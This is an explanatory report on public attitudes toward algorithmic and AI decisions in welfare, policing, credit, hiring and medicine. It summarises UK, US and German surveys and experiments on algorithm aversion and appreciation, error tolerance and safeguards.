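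In Verasight's poll, far fewer people insisted on a human for dietary advice than for interpreting lab data and health records. This is harder to reconcile with the theory that people mainly fear AI will neglect what is unique about them, since a suitable diet depends on a person's habits, tastes and illnesses. Concern about the harm from mistakes fits the result better, because poor dietary advice is usually easier to correct than a misread test result or a wrong dose.

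People's belief that they are unique also doesn't explain why young adults became so much more pessimistic between 2022 and 2026. That belief is unlikely to have changed so much in four years, while AI and its reputation changed a great deal.

Opposition to AI in insurance is the clearest sign that people worry about more than software missing their unusual circumstances. Some people may fear that too, since a claim can depend on such circumstances. But even if a system took every detail of a patient's history into account, the patient might still suspect the insurer of using it to find a reason not to pay. Personalisation removed resistance in an experiment about medical care, where people could assume that the provider was trying to help. It would probably do less for a claims system, because many patients doubt that the insurer is on their side.

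## What do people think of algorithms in welfare, policing and the courts?

A person who needs welfare benefits usually has only one agency to apply to, and a pedestrian can't choose which police force scans the street, whereas someone who dislikes how a bank or employer judges applicants can try another. The state's decisions also carry public authority, so a mistaken fraud flag can stop a family's income and a mistaken face match can lead to an arrest.

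However, people seem to trust the state with their data at least as much as they trust companies. In a 2025/26 survey by DSIT, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 75% of adults were comfortable with the public sector using data to uncover patterns and trends, compared with 54% for businesses. For making better decisions and delivering services, the figures were almost equal, at 79% and 77%. These questions were about data in general, and someone who is happy for the state to study trends may still not want software to judge their own benefit claim.

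### Why do police cameras get a better rating than benefits software?

In the UK survey from late 2024, far more people saw a benefit in police facial recognition than in software that assesses welfare eligibility, and fewer were concerned about facial recognition. The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute also asked people to pick benefits and concerns from a list for each use. The table shows the options that were similar for both uses.

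| Benefit or concern | Police facial recognition | Welfare eligibility |
|---|---|---|
| Faster | 89% | 52% |
| More accurate than staff | 66% | 23% |
| Less accurate than staff | 13% | 35% |
| Staff would rely on it too heavily | 57% | 60% |
| Hard to tell who is responsible for a mistake | 45% | 52% |
| Could share personal information with third parties | 56% | 47% |

People worried about overreliance almost equally for police facial recognition and for software that judges benefit claims, and they worried more about their data when the police were involved. The big difference was in how well they expected the software to work. Two-thirds thought facial recognition would identify people more accurately than police officers do, while less than a quarter thought software would judge benefit claims more accurately than welfare officers. This may be because searching thousands of faces for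 a match is hard for a human, while judging a claim seems to need human judgment. Indeed, 60% thought software would be less able than welfare officers to take account of individual circumstances.

The comparison is incomplete because the list for facial recognition left out individual circumstances and the list for welfare left out false accusations, which worried 54% when the subject was policing. The facial recognition options also referred to "wanted criminals and missing persons". Most respondents presumably don't expect to be either, so they could imagine the cameras protecting them without imagining being picked out themselves.

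### What people accept from the police

Fewer people support police facial recognition than see a benefit in it. The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) reports a January 2025 survey of 3,920 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales, drawn at random from a panel. It found that 64% supported police use and 11% opposed it, but only 14% supported it strongly. Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets* found that support was also 64% for 40 new vans that scan faces in town centres and high-crime areas, while 17% opposed them.

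The government survey described four ways in which the police might use the technology:

| Use | At least sometimes acceptable | Always acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing a picture from a crime scene with police images | 97% | 36% |
| Scanning passers-by to find vulnerable people | 91% | 31% |
| Scanning passers-by to find suspects | 88% | 24% |
| Photographing someone in the street to check their identity | 84% | 17% |

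"At least sometimes" is an easy standard to meet. On the stricter standard of "always or usually" acceptable, 59% accepted the police scanning passers-by for suspects. More people accepted live scanning at airports (81%) than on residential streets (37%). In the use described, an officer reviewed each match before approaching anyone, so respondents were accepting decision support. The survey does not show that they would accept an arrest based on the software alone.

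Outright opposition depended partly on how the question was asked. Among the 306 people who said that scanning for suspects was never acceptable, 54% then accepted it for murder cases, and only 30% still rejected it for every offence on a list. They may have been thinking of minor offences such as shoplifting when they first answered. When people were asked what they would do if they knew the police were scanning faces in a public area, 67% said it would not affect whether they went there, 17% would consider avoiding the area or spending less time in it, and 4% would avoid it completely.

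Londoners also combine support for police facial recognition with worry about it. Jaffer (2026), in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*, reports an Opinium poll in which 70% supported some police use of the technology, two-thirds worried that errors could lead to the arrest of innocent people, and half saw a risk of racial bias. A company that sells facial verification commissioned the poll. The British Transport Police confirmed no matches in the first six months of a trial at London railway stations, and the force attributes this partly to a deliberately high threshold for alerts. The lack of matches weakens the case for the cameras at those stations, but the poll came too early in the year to show whether it has made passengers less supportive.

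The government has since said it will introduce a law on facial recognition and similar technologies, with a new independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards. The Home Office set out these plans in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published in November.

### Black and Asian respondents

Support is weaker among people who have more reason to expect that a mistake will affect them. In the UK survey, over half of Black and Asian respondents were concerned about police facial recognition, a much higher share than among the general public. Black respondents were also more concerned than the public about welfare software.

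These differences could reflect other characteristics, such as income, so Sippy and colleagues used a regression to compare people with similar political views, incomes, digital skills, ages and education. On the scale from −3 to +3, Asian respondents still scored the net benefit of facial recognition 0.39 points lower than people who were neither Black nor Asian, and Black respondents scored it 0.36 points lower.

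For welfare, Black respondents' score was 0.20 points lower, which could be due to chance. There were so few Black respondents that the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.6 points lower to 0.2 points higher, so the result doesn't show that ethnicity is irrelevant to views on welfare software. Asian respondents were, if anything, slightly more favourable to it than other people, so minority groups don't all share the same view.

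Sippy and colleagues connect the concern about policing with research showing that facial recognition can be biased against minority ethnic groups. Distrust of the police may be another reason. In the Home Office survey, 81% of people who trusted the police completely supported facial recognition, compared with 30% of those who did not trust them at all. White respondents were more likely than others to support it, and Black respondents were more likely to oppose it. People from ethnic minorities were also more likely to say they would avoid an area where the police were using it. The Home Office did not report whether Black and white people with the same trust in the police still disagreed, so we can't tell how much of the opposition would disappear if the software made equally few errors for everyone.

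### Welfare claimants and everyone else

Benefit claimants offer a more direct comparison, because the software would decide on their own income. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) asked claimants and non-claimants in the United States and the UK whether a public servant or an AI program should decide on benefit claims. In the first American study's scenarios, public servants took eight weeks, while the program was one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejected 5% to 30% more claims. For each combination of speed and error, 987 respondents marked a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program), either giving their own view or guessing that of the other group.

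On average, Americans would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved, and respondents in a second study, in the UK, would accept 5 points more. Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let AI decide at every combination of speed and accuracy, but the average gaps were modest, at 5.9 points on the scale in the United States and 5.7 in the UK. Non-claimants were not enthusiastic either. When the AI was as fast and accurate as public servants, the British average was 45.4, slightly in favor of human decision-makers.

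In a third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants and non-claimants cared about errors such as wrongful rejections to a similar degree. But claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, even though they are the people waiting for the money. Perhaps they doubt that a faster system would pay them sooner, but the study had no question about this.

Non-claimants in the UK study also overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI, by 4.2 points, even though the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Those who had claimed other benefits in the past, or who knew claimants, did not guess noticeably better. Claimants' guesses about non-claimants were accurate on average. Claimants made up only 20% of the representative American sample, so an ordinary opinion poll on welfare software mostly records the views of people the software doesn't assess,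 and those people can't reliably judge what claimants want.

The first two studies were run in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, with participants recruited through the survey platform Prolific, according to *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (2024), an earlier version of the paper. The gap between the groups is probably better evidence than the exact rate at which people accept more errors to save weeks of waiting.

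### Left and right, libertarian and authoritarian

Political values also divide people more on policing and welfare than on medicine. For their chapter in the July 2025 British Social Attitudes report, Sippy and colleagues placed respondents on two standard scales. The left-right scale uses statements about issues such as redistribution and big business, and the libertarian-authoritarian scale uses statements about obedience, tradition and the punishment of crime. They compared the third of respondents at each end of each scale.

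The widest gap was between authoritarians and libertarians over police facial recognition, which had an average net score of 1.6 among authoritarians and 0.7 among libertarians. Even libertarians, on average, saw more good than harm in the technology. Both groups averaged 1.4 for cancer scans. People on the left and right disagreed most about welfare.

These scores reflect different worries. On the left, 63% feared that facial recognition could lead to false accusations, compared with 45% on the right. For welfare software, 43% on the left and 28% on the right thought it might be less accurate than welfare officers, while 23% on the left and 8% on the right expected it to discriminate. Faster decisions were expected by 49% on the left and 55% on the right.

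The regression table shows how much the net score rises with each one-point move towards the right or the authoritarian end, if everything else in the model stays the same.

| Use | One point further right | One point more authoritarian |
|---|---|---|
| Police facial recognition | +0.18 | +0.52 |
| Welfare eligibility | +0.32 | +0.40 |
| Loan repayment risk | +0.23 | +0.21 |
| Cancer risk from a scan | +0.08 | No clear effect |

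Opinions on facial recognition therefore follow views about order and authority much more than views about economics. This is unsurprising because one of the scales already covers punishing crime. Both kinds of view matter for opinions on welfare. NatCen's *Political attitudes shape public perceptions of artificial intelligence* (2025), the press release for the chapter, says that political values "strongly" influence attitudes to AI. This is an overstatement, because all the characteristics in the model together account for about 16% of the variation in scores for facial recognition and 9% for welfare, and a single survey can't show that values cause the differences.

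People on the left and right agree more about rules for AI than about its uses. Laws and regulations would make 76% of people on the left and 70% on the right more comfortable with AI.

### Trust in public services that use AI

When pollsters ask about AI in public services without naming a tool, the answers are much less favourable. Opinium surveyed 2,050 UK adults for the research foundation Nesta in November 2025, and Nesta published the results in December. *Five essential insights for public sector managers on AI and public trust* reports that 41% leaned towards the view that AI is dangerous or unproven and should not be used in the public sector, while 29% thought it should be widely adopted.

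Support was highest for the health service (38% in favour, 31% opposed) and lowest for defence (28% in favour, 37% opposed) and for policing and criminal justice (28% in favour, 38% opposed). For social care, 29% were in favour and 34% opposed. A survey by the ONS (2025), the UK's national statistics office, found a similar order that August. People were most likely to trust transport, healthcare and education services to use AI for some tasks, and least likely to trust social care and defence. The share who would trust at least one service had fallen from 58% in November 2024 to 54%.

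Nesta's article reports that 23% of people trust the public sector to use AI responsibly, but the Nesta press release on the same poll reports 40%. Neither explains the difference, so the safest reading is that fewer than half of people trust it to do so.

The gap between the 28% for policing and the 64% who support police facial recognition may come from the wording of the questions. "AI in policing and criminal justice" could bring to mind anything from a camera to a computer that passes sentence, whereas the other question named a tool with an obvious purpose. Nesta also found high support for a specific tool in social care. After workshops of about three and a half hours on Magic Notes, software that transcribes and summarises social workers' meetings, 74% of the 137 participants thought its benefits outweighed its risks. The result is weak evidence about attitudes to algorithmic decisions,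 because the software does not decide who gets care and Nesta promotes such workshops as a way to build confidence in AI.

The poll also grouped the police with the courts, so it is a poor guide to what Britons think of software that advises judges. Only a minority accepted a role for software in the American polls on parole, which suggests that Britons might like such software less than facial recognition.

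Many people want a say before the state adopts such tools. In Nesta's poll, 52% thought the public should be consulted before AI is introduced in the public sector, while 20% would leave the decision to experts. When asked what should count for more in judging a new tool, 46% chose public support and 18% chose financial considerations. People often can't go elsewhere for these services, and consultation may be the nearest substitute for that choice.

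### The exam grades of 2020

The best-known British failure was in exam grading, rather than welfare or crime. When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, the authorities in all four UK nations cancelled exams and used statistical models to help award grades. The data included schools' past results, so a strong pupil at a school with a weak record could be marked down. *A-level results* (Elbanna and Engesmo, 2020) reports that nearly 40% of A-level grades in England, Wales and Northern Ireland were lower than teachers' assessments. Students protested that the system was biased against poorer pupils, and the government gave them the grades their teachers had estimated.

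The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Securing public confidence in algorithms* concluded that all four nations' models had failed to command public confidence. The regulator also feared that the affair had damaged confidence in statistical models more widely, but it did not measure this. Such damage is plausible, because earlier research cited by Dong and colleagues found that people who lost trust in one government agency's AI also lost trust in other agencies' AI.

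A YouGov poll of more than 2,000 people soon after the crisis is the closest thing to a measurement. *The public don't trust computer algorithms to make decisions about them*, from BCS, the UK's professional body for computing, reports that 53% of respondents trusted no organisation to use algorithms when making judgements about them. Only 7% trusted the education sector to do so, compared with 17% for the health service and 11% for the police.

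The exam grades may not explain the 7%, because social services and the armed forces scored just as low without any such scandal. People aged 18 to 24, the group closest in age to the students affected, also trusted algorithms in education more (16%) than people over 55 did (5%). Above all, the poll has no earlier figures for comparison. No study appears to have isolated the effect of the exam crisis on attitudes, which would require asking the same questions before and after August 2020. By 2025, education was among the services that Britons would most trust to use AI, but the ONS asked about "some tasks" and not about judging people, so this doesn't show that confidence has recovered.

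## Do people judge an algorithm more harshly than the human it replaces?

Most polls on algorithmic decisions ask only about the algorithm, so their results don't show whether people would be more comfortable with a human. In Quinnipiac University's 2025 poll, for example, 27% of Americans were comfortable with AI screening loan applications, but the question did not cover a bank employee doing the same work. If only 30% would have been comfortable with the employee, nearly all the discomfort would come from having anyone judge one's finances, and replacing the software with a person would satisfy very few people. If 80% would have been comfortable with the employee, most of the discomfort would come from the software.

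A human baseline can change what a result means. Consumer Reports found nearly the same demand for a list of factors whether an AI or people refused a loan, so the demand after an AI refusal may not reflect distrust of AI.

Some experiments include human decision-makers for comparison with algorithms. They suggest that people are strict with both. On average, people judge the human more favourably, most clearly in hiring and criminal justice, but the gap is often small, and some studies find no gap or one that favours the algorithm.

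### Algorithm aversion

The best-known experiments studied people who use an algorithm to make forecasts, not people whose applications it decides. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) is named after people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. In its first experiment, 361 people played a business school admissions officer and used real application data to predict how well past students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same data.

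Before the main task, each participant saw the results of their own 15 practice forecasts, the model's results, both, or neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10. The model earned more, averaging $1.78 compared with $1.38 for the participants. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not.

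Three more experiments had the same result, including one in which people chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's. Of the people who saw both the model's and the human's results, 83% saw the model do better. Even they were generally less likely to bet on it than people who had never seen it perform.

People seem to have forgiven their own mistakes more easily than the model's. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. People's own forecasts had larger errors, but average confidence in them was 2.70 among those who had seen no results and 2.47 among those who had seen their own, a difference that could be due to chance.

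Unrealistic expectations may have contributed. In a different task, participants had to rank US states by their number of airline passengers. Those with no experience of the task expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed 6. They expected to get 17 right themselves, but would have got about 2.

### Algorithm appreciation

Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported an apparently opposite result in *Algorithm appreciation*. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then let them revise the guess after receiving advice. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Some read that it came from an algorithm, and the rest that it came from other people.

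The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Participants moved their guesses towards the advice by an average of 0.45 of the distance when it came from an algorithm, and 0.30 when it came from people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163 would change to 152 with the first weight and 149 with the second. The label had a similar effect when participants predicted the chart position of songs and how attractive one person would find another. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result for attraction, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

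The two sets of experiments are compatible, because Logg and colleagues measured the first impressions of people who had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. In the earlier experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had not seen the model's results either preferred it or were about evenly divided, so the two teams broadly agree on how people treat an algorithm they know little about. Dietvorst and colleagues also showed how people respond after seeing the model make mistakes.

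People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on whose judgment it would replace. In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, 88% of participants staked their bonus on an algorithm over another participant's estimate, but only 66% chose it over their own. Some apparent aversion to algorithms may therefore be overconfidence in one's own judgment. Overconfidence can't explain all of it, because seeing the model err also put people off when the alternative was a stranger's judgment.

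Neither result applies directly to decisions about loans or jobs. The participants used the algorithm to earn money from accurate forecasts, and it made no decisions about them. In most of these experiments the human was an ordinary participant, whereas a bank would replace a trained loan officer. Applicants also see one decision about themselves, and perhaps a news story about a failure such as the exam grades of 2020, but rarely a record of the software's errors next to the officer's.

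### When the algorithm decides about a person

Araujo and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 958 people in the Netherlands. Respondents were mostly concerned about the risks of automated decisions in general and had mixed opinions of their fairness and usefulness. But when the researchers presented specific decisions in the media, health and justice, made either by AI or by human experts, respondents often rated the AI's decisions as highly as the experts' or higher.

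A poll with only the general questions would have shown that people were worried, but not how they judged algorithms compared with humans. Araujo and colleagues excluded about 28% of the scenario answers because respondents failed a check on what they had read, but including those answers made little difference to the results.

Germans were more critical of full automation. Kern, Gerdon and colleagues (2022), in *Humans versus machines*, analyse the same vignette experiment as Gerdon's dissertation. They questioned 3,930 members of a probability panel in July 2021. Each respondent read four short scenarios, set in a bank, a workplace, a prison and an employment agency. In the employment agency, for example, the decision might be whether a job seeker gets a support measure. The researchers varied who made it:

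- a computer program decided automatically;
- the program recommended a decision and an employee made it;
- an employee compared the data on the job seeker with data on earlier cases and decided without a recommendation.

People rated full automation as less fair than the versions in which an employee decided, and the difference was largest for hiring and firing and for early release from prison. Overall, human decisions seemed about as fair with a recommendation as without one, and in the bank they seemed fairer with one. Ratings of fairness and acceptability were strongly correlated (0.91).

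However, even in the human version, the employee used information from a computer program. Respondents who disliked any use of such programs would have rated all three versions lower. The experiment therefore shows that people object to removing the human, but not how they would compare a caseworker who uses software with one who works without it.

Henning and Langenbach (2024) also found, in an experiment with 4,250 participants and three kinds of public decision, that people often see automated decisions as less fair than human ones. But the gap largely closed when the decision came with reasons specific to the individual case. Giving reasons improved the ratings of human decisions too, so people were not holding machines to a special standard.

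The outcome can also affect how people judge an algorithm compared with a human. In the workplace experiments by Choi and Chao, people rated favourable decisions as fairer than unfavourable ones, whether a human or an AI had made them. They rated the AI as fairer than a human only when the decision went against them.

### How many errors would people accept?

People may also reject algorithms because they expect too many mistakes. Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021), in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring and recidivism*, tested this with a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany. Interviewers asked about the Schufa, the agency whose scores help German lenders and landlords decide whom to accept. They asked how many of 100 insolvent people the Schufa mistakenly assesses as solvent, and how many such mistakes would be acceptable. They asked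 the same about the opposite mistake, and about programs that assess job applicants, offenders and people's health behaviour.

Across the four uses, people expected errors in roughly 20% to 30% of cases but would accept them in only 5% to 7%. The gap was 14 percentage points for credit scoring and 16 to 21 points for the other three.

If 1,000 loan applicants defaulted at 2.1% a year, the rate the researchers report for German consumers, 21 would default and 979 would repay. The table shows the most errors that respondents would accept for these applicants, on average.

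| | Will default | Will repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as a risk | 20 | 58 | 78 |
| Cleared | 1 | 921 | 922 |
| Total | 21 | 979 | 1,000 |

The model may miss one defaulter and raise 58 false alarms. Of the 78 applicants it flags, only 20, or 26%, would default. People expected each error rate to be 14 percentage points higher, which would mean about four missed defaulters and almost 200 good payers wrongly flagged.

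Respondents accepted similar error rates, about 5% for misses and 6% for false alarms. In total, these rates mean far more false alarms than misses, mainly because 47 times as many people repay as default. Rebitschek and colleagues find it puzzling that people accept more false alarms, since nearly everyone in Germany repays and can only be harmed by a false alarm. They suggest that people fear harm to the economy more than harm to themselves. But respondents gave their answers per 100 people and never saw the totals.

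The paper also gives 63% as the share of flagged people who would have to be real defaulters, which seems to contradict the 26%. The researchers calculated this share for each respondent and then averaged the results. Anyone who would accept no false alarms counts as 100%, which raises the average.

No real credit score comes close to the accuracy people want. Statisticians often measure a model's accuracy as the chance that it rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repays. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The Schufa reports 0.81 for its banking score, while the errors in the table correspond to about 0.95 by the researchers' simplified method.

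On average, respondents estimated the accuracy of the Schufa's credit scores at 0.80, which is almost exactly right. Only 45.5% clearly underestimated the errors in credit scoring, and 33% overestimated them, although Rebitschek and colleagues write that most respondents underestimated the errors. Their claim is true of COMPAS, a program used in the United States to predict whether offenders will commit another crime, because 61% of respondents overestimated its accuracy.

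The findings so far do not show a prejudice against algorithms. In questions about job applicants, offenders and health behaviour, the researchers asked a random half of the sample about a computer program and the other half about a human expert, such as a personnel manager. People expected about as many errors from the experts as from the programs, and there was no consistent difference in how many errors they would accept from each.

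The survey found some small differences. People expected a program to overlook about five fewer of every 100 suitable job applicants than a personnel manager would, yet they were slightly less willing to accept its errors. Respondents under 30 would accept about four more errors per 100 from an algorithm than from a human, while older people would accept one or two more from the human. The survey didn't compare algorithms with humans for credit scoring, so we can't be sure that Germans would be as strict with a loan officer as with the Schufa.

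### Choosing between a judge and an algorithm

People may prefer a human to an algorithm even when they know that both perform equally well. Bansak and Paulson tested this for loans and for defendants awaiting trial. In the loan experiment, bank managers had an advantage of 4.3 percentage points. In the pretrial experiment, Americans chose who should decide whether to jail or release a defendant. They saw the share of defendants who committed a crime after being released by mistake, and the shares of low-risk white and minority defendants who were kept in jail by mistake.

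Respondents chose the judge over the algorithm by 7.6 percentage points, or about 54% to 46%, although the two performed equally well on average. This is a mild preference, but it could lead people to choose the option that results in more crime. The algorithm needed a crime rate eight points lower than the judge's to be chosen half the time, so with a rate only five points lower, it would still have been chosen less often than the judge.

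About 40% of respondents thought that real judges are both fairer than algorithms and better at keeping crime down, and this group chose the judge 63% of the time. Another 33% thought algorithms were better on both counts and chose the algorithm 56% of the time. Republicans favoured the judge by 12.7 points and Democrats by 4.5. Perhaps many respondents didn't fully believe the figures they were shown and relied on their existing views. If so, part of the preference for judges is a belief about performance, which better evidence might change.

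People evaluated algorithms and human judges by nearly the same criteria. Crime mattered most, followed by the wrongful detention of minority defendants, the wrongful detention of white defendants, and the difference between the two groups. Racial fairness had about the same small weight for both algorithms and judges, although Bansak and Paulson had thought it might count for more when an algorithm decides, given the public debate about biased software.

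Newer research also suggests that people give up some equality between groups for accuracy. *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* (Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues, 2025) compared algorithms that ignore traits such as race with algorithms designed to reduce differences in impact between groups. Support for the second kind fell sharply as its accuracy dropped below that of the first. The experiment compared algorithms only with each other, so it can't show whether people would want a human decision-maker to make the same trade-off.

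### Is a preference for humans a mistake?

Someone who prefers a human judge to an algorithm is not necessarily being irrational. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2025) distinguish choosing a human over an algorithm that generally performs better from "softer" forms of aversion, in which people prefer humans in the abstract without clear evidence about which is better. Opinion polls rarely give respondents such evidence, so at most they detect the softer kind. A respondent who has no performance figures and trusts a familiar loan officer over unknown software may simply be cautious.

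An AI label can also reduce people's confidence in a decision when nothing else changes. *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence?*, a study of junior high school students, describes earlier research in which undergraduates could not reliably tell whether a person or AI had marked their essays, but had less confidence in the marks once they learned that they came from AI. In the weight-guessing experiment, the algorithm label had made people trust the same number more. One possible reason is that those participants could use the advice as they liked, while the students had to accept their marks. But the school study also cites research in which people found AI decisions fairer, so it is unclear whether the label raises or lowers trust even among people subject to the decision.

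The strongest comparisons are also getting old. The Dutch and German studies and the experiment by Bansak and Paulson all use data from before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. American opinion of AI has since become more negative, which may have widened the gap in favour of humans. But the polls that recorded this change covered only AI, so they can't show whether people have also lost confidence in bank managers, recruiters and judges.

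## Why does acceptance differ from one kind of decision to another?

In Britain, people rate software that looks for cancer far more highly than software that judges loan applications or welfare claims. Researchers suggest that people may care whether the software would do the job better than a human, whether the job calls for attention to the individual, whether it seems to be a matter of fact or opinion, how much is at stake, or which data the software uses. An ordinary survey can't separate these explanations, because a hospital scan and a loan application differ in most of these respects.

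### Six uses in a UK government experiment

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024) reports a conjoint experiment with 4,225 UK adults, recruited online in August 2023. Each respondent chose the scenario they preferred from each of five pairs. Every scenario combined a use of AI with a possible benefit and a possible risk. For example, a respondent might choose between software that screens CVs faster but could be biased and software that detects cancer more cheaply but could expose personal information to theft.

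The analysts used these choices to score each feature. The score is the estimated chance, in per cent, that people pick a scenario with that feature, and 50 is the baseline. All respondents saw the risk, and half also saw a safeguard against it.

| Use of AI | Score with risk only | Score with risk and safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Detect cancer from an X-ray | 76.7 | 74.6 |
| Identify people who need help with energy bills | 61.4 | 58.3 |
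| Assess eligibility for welfare benefits | 44.5 | 46.2 |
| Screen CVs | 40.4 | 42.1 |
| Mark students' homework | 33.2 | 34.2 |
| Assess the risk that someone fails to repay a loan | 32.8 | 35.5 |

Among people who saw only the risk, what the AI was used for accounted for 60.9% of their decision-making, the risk for 24.1% and the benefit for 14.9%. These weights don't describe public opinion in general, because the weight of a category in a conjoint analysis normally depends on how much people prefer its best option to its worst. People liked cancer detection much more than the other uses listed, and without it, the use would probably have counted for less.

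The benefits may have mattered little because the descriptions were vague. Respondents read that the AI "could be" more accurate, faster, cheaper or less likely to discriminate than other approaches, without any figures. Only a lower risk of discrimination scored noticeably above 50, at 54.5, while greater accuracy scored 49.3. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation suggests that people already assume such benefits when they read about a use like cancer detection. When Wang and colleagues gave American job seekers actual error rates, accuracy mattered about as much as having a human make the decision.

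The scores alone are evidence against two simple explanations. People did not prefer AI for homework over cancer, although they should have if they objected to it mainly where a mistake does the most harm. Loan risk is probably the most numerical task on the list, so it should not have come last if people trusted software with numbers but not with judgement.

The order of the lower-ranked uses also depends on the survey. In this experiment, people preferred AI for welfare claims to AI for loans, but in the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey a year later, loans scored better. Opinion of welfare software may have worsened in between, but the questions also differed. In one survey people chose where AI should work, and in the other they rated each use separately. Cancer detection ranked above both uses in both surveys, and by a wider gap than the one between loans and welfare, so an explanation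 has to account for that wider gap first.

### Reading the scores for safeguards

The next table shows the six risks and the safeguard that the researchers paired with each.

| Risk | Score alone | Safeguard | Score of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of personal information | 38.2 | Information is safe and secure | 46.2 |
| Bias against certain groups | 43.3 | Bias is identified and reduced | 44.7 |
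| Hard to know who is responsible for a mistake | 50.8 | A human is always responsible | 56.8 |
| Decisions are hard to challenge | 52.3 | People can appeal | 51.4 |
| Decisions are hard to understand | 56.0 | Reasons can be explained | 47.9 |
| People won't know that AI is in use | 59.8 | The use of AI is made clear | 53.0 |

The six scores in each column average 50, so each one only shows how a risk, or a risk paired with a safeguard, compares with the other five. Secrecy scored 59.8 because people minded it less than the theft of their data, not because they liked it. Even if all six safeguards made people more willing to accept AI, the average would still be 50, and the pairs with the least helpful safeguards would score lower than their risks did alone. So the lower score for secrecy with a promised explanation, and the fall from 52.3 to 51.4 with a chance to appeal, don't mean that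 these safeguards reduce acceptance.

The scores show that people preferred having a human who is always responsible to the other five safeguards, when each safeguard was considered together with its risk. This doesn't quite mean that they preferred decision support, because the human responsible for a decision need not be the one who makes it. The scores also don't show how much any safeguard would raise acceptance, because nobody chose between a scenario with a safeguard and the same scenario without one.

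Seeing the safeguards also did little to change how people ranked the uses. Cancer detection led loan assessment by 44 points among people who saw only risks and by 39 points among those who also saw safeguards.

### Ability and individual treatment

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, tested two of the explanations together. They argue that people prefer AI to a human only if they think AI is more capable at the task and the task doesn't require treatment tailored to the individual. Their meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier research, covered 442 results from 163 studies that compared people's reactions to AI and to humans, with 82,078 participants in total. The studies covered 93 kinds of decision, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), and a group of coders rated each kind for how capable AI seemed and how much individual treatment was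 needed.

The researchers measured preferences with Cohen's *d*, the difference between the average reactions to AI and to humans, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual reactions vary. When both conditions held, *d* was 0.27, in favour of AI. Otherwise it was −0.50, in favour of humans. If reactions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reaction to AI would be more favourable than a randomly chosen reaction to a human about 58% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second.

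The supplement to the study gives separate results for the four combinations. These are the figures after Qin and colleagues removed eight extreme results:

| | Little need for individual treatment | Great need for individual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

In the meta-analysis, people were averse to AI if they thought it less capable than a person or thought the task called for individual treatment, and having both drawbacks made the aversion no stronger. Fraud detection has neither drawback, since software can check far more transactions than a person can and nobody needs individual treatment. That fits the approval of fraud alerts in the Consumer Reports survey. Job interviews seem to call for individual treatment, so even a capable AI interviewer could put people off. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, links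 this to people's wish to be seen as distinct from others, which is close to the uniqueness account of resistance to medical AI. The meta-analysis includes the original experiments on that account, so it is not entirely independent support for it.

The findings also call for caution because coders, not the study participants, judged what AI can do and which tasks are personal. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* points out that a recruiter may see CV screening as impersonal while applicants see it as very personal. A single rating per task hides that disagreement, and in decisions about people's lives the applicant's view is usually the one that matters for acceptance.

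The studies in the meta-analysis also date from 2022 or earlier, and many were about things other than decisions about people, such as restaurant robots, machine-written news and self-driving cars. Results varied widely even where AI seemed capable and the task impersonal. Qin and colleagues estimate that 80% of such studies would produce a *d* between −0.14 and 0.67, which is from a slight preference for humans to a clear preference for AI.

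Cancer is the hardest case for the theory to explain. MIT Sloan cites skin cancer diagnosis as a task for which people avoid AI, however good it is, because they want individual treatment. Yet British respondents put cancer detection at or near the top of every list. The British surveys did not ask people to choose between AI and a doctor, which may explain part of the conflict. People may also regard reading a scan as technical work and diagnosing a patient as personal work. That distinction would make the findings consistent with the theory, but it also shows how easy it is to decide whether a task is "personal" after seeing how people react to it.

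### Does the method create some of the differences?

Qin and colleagues also found that the preference for AI was stronger when studies measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour. The reverse happened in hiring, where applicants chose AI interviewers although people in polls said they disliked them. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because behaviour in many of the older experiments meant following advice from a machine or a person, and choosing the machine did not lead to an earlier interview.

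The preference for AI was also stronger when separate groups judged the AI and the human than when the same people judged both. People who see only an algorithm may find it reasonable and notice what it lacks only when they compare it with a human.

Preferences also varied with the kind of AI and the country. People favoured physical robots more than software without a body, which is a disadvantage for loan and welfare systems. Appreciation of AI was greater in countries with low unemployment, which Lu attributes to less fear of losing one's job to AI. Aversion was greater in countries with more education and internet use. Lu's explanation is plausible but untested, since the countries also differ in many other ways.

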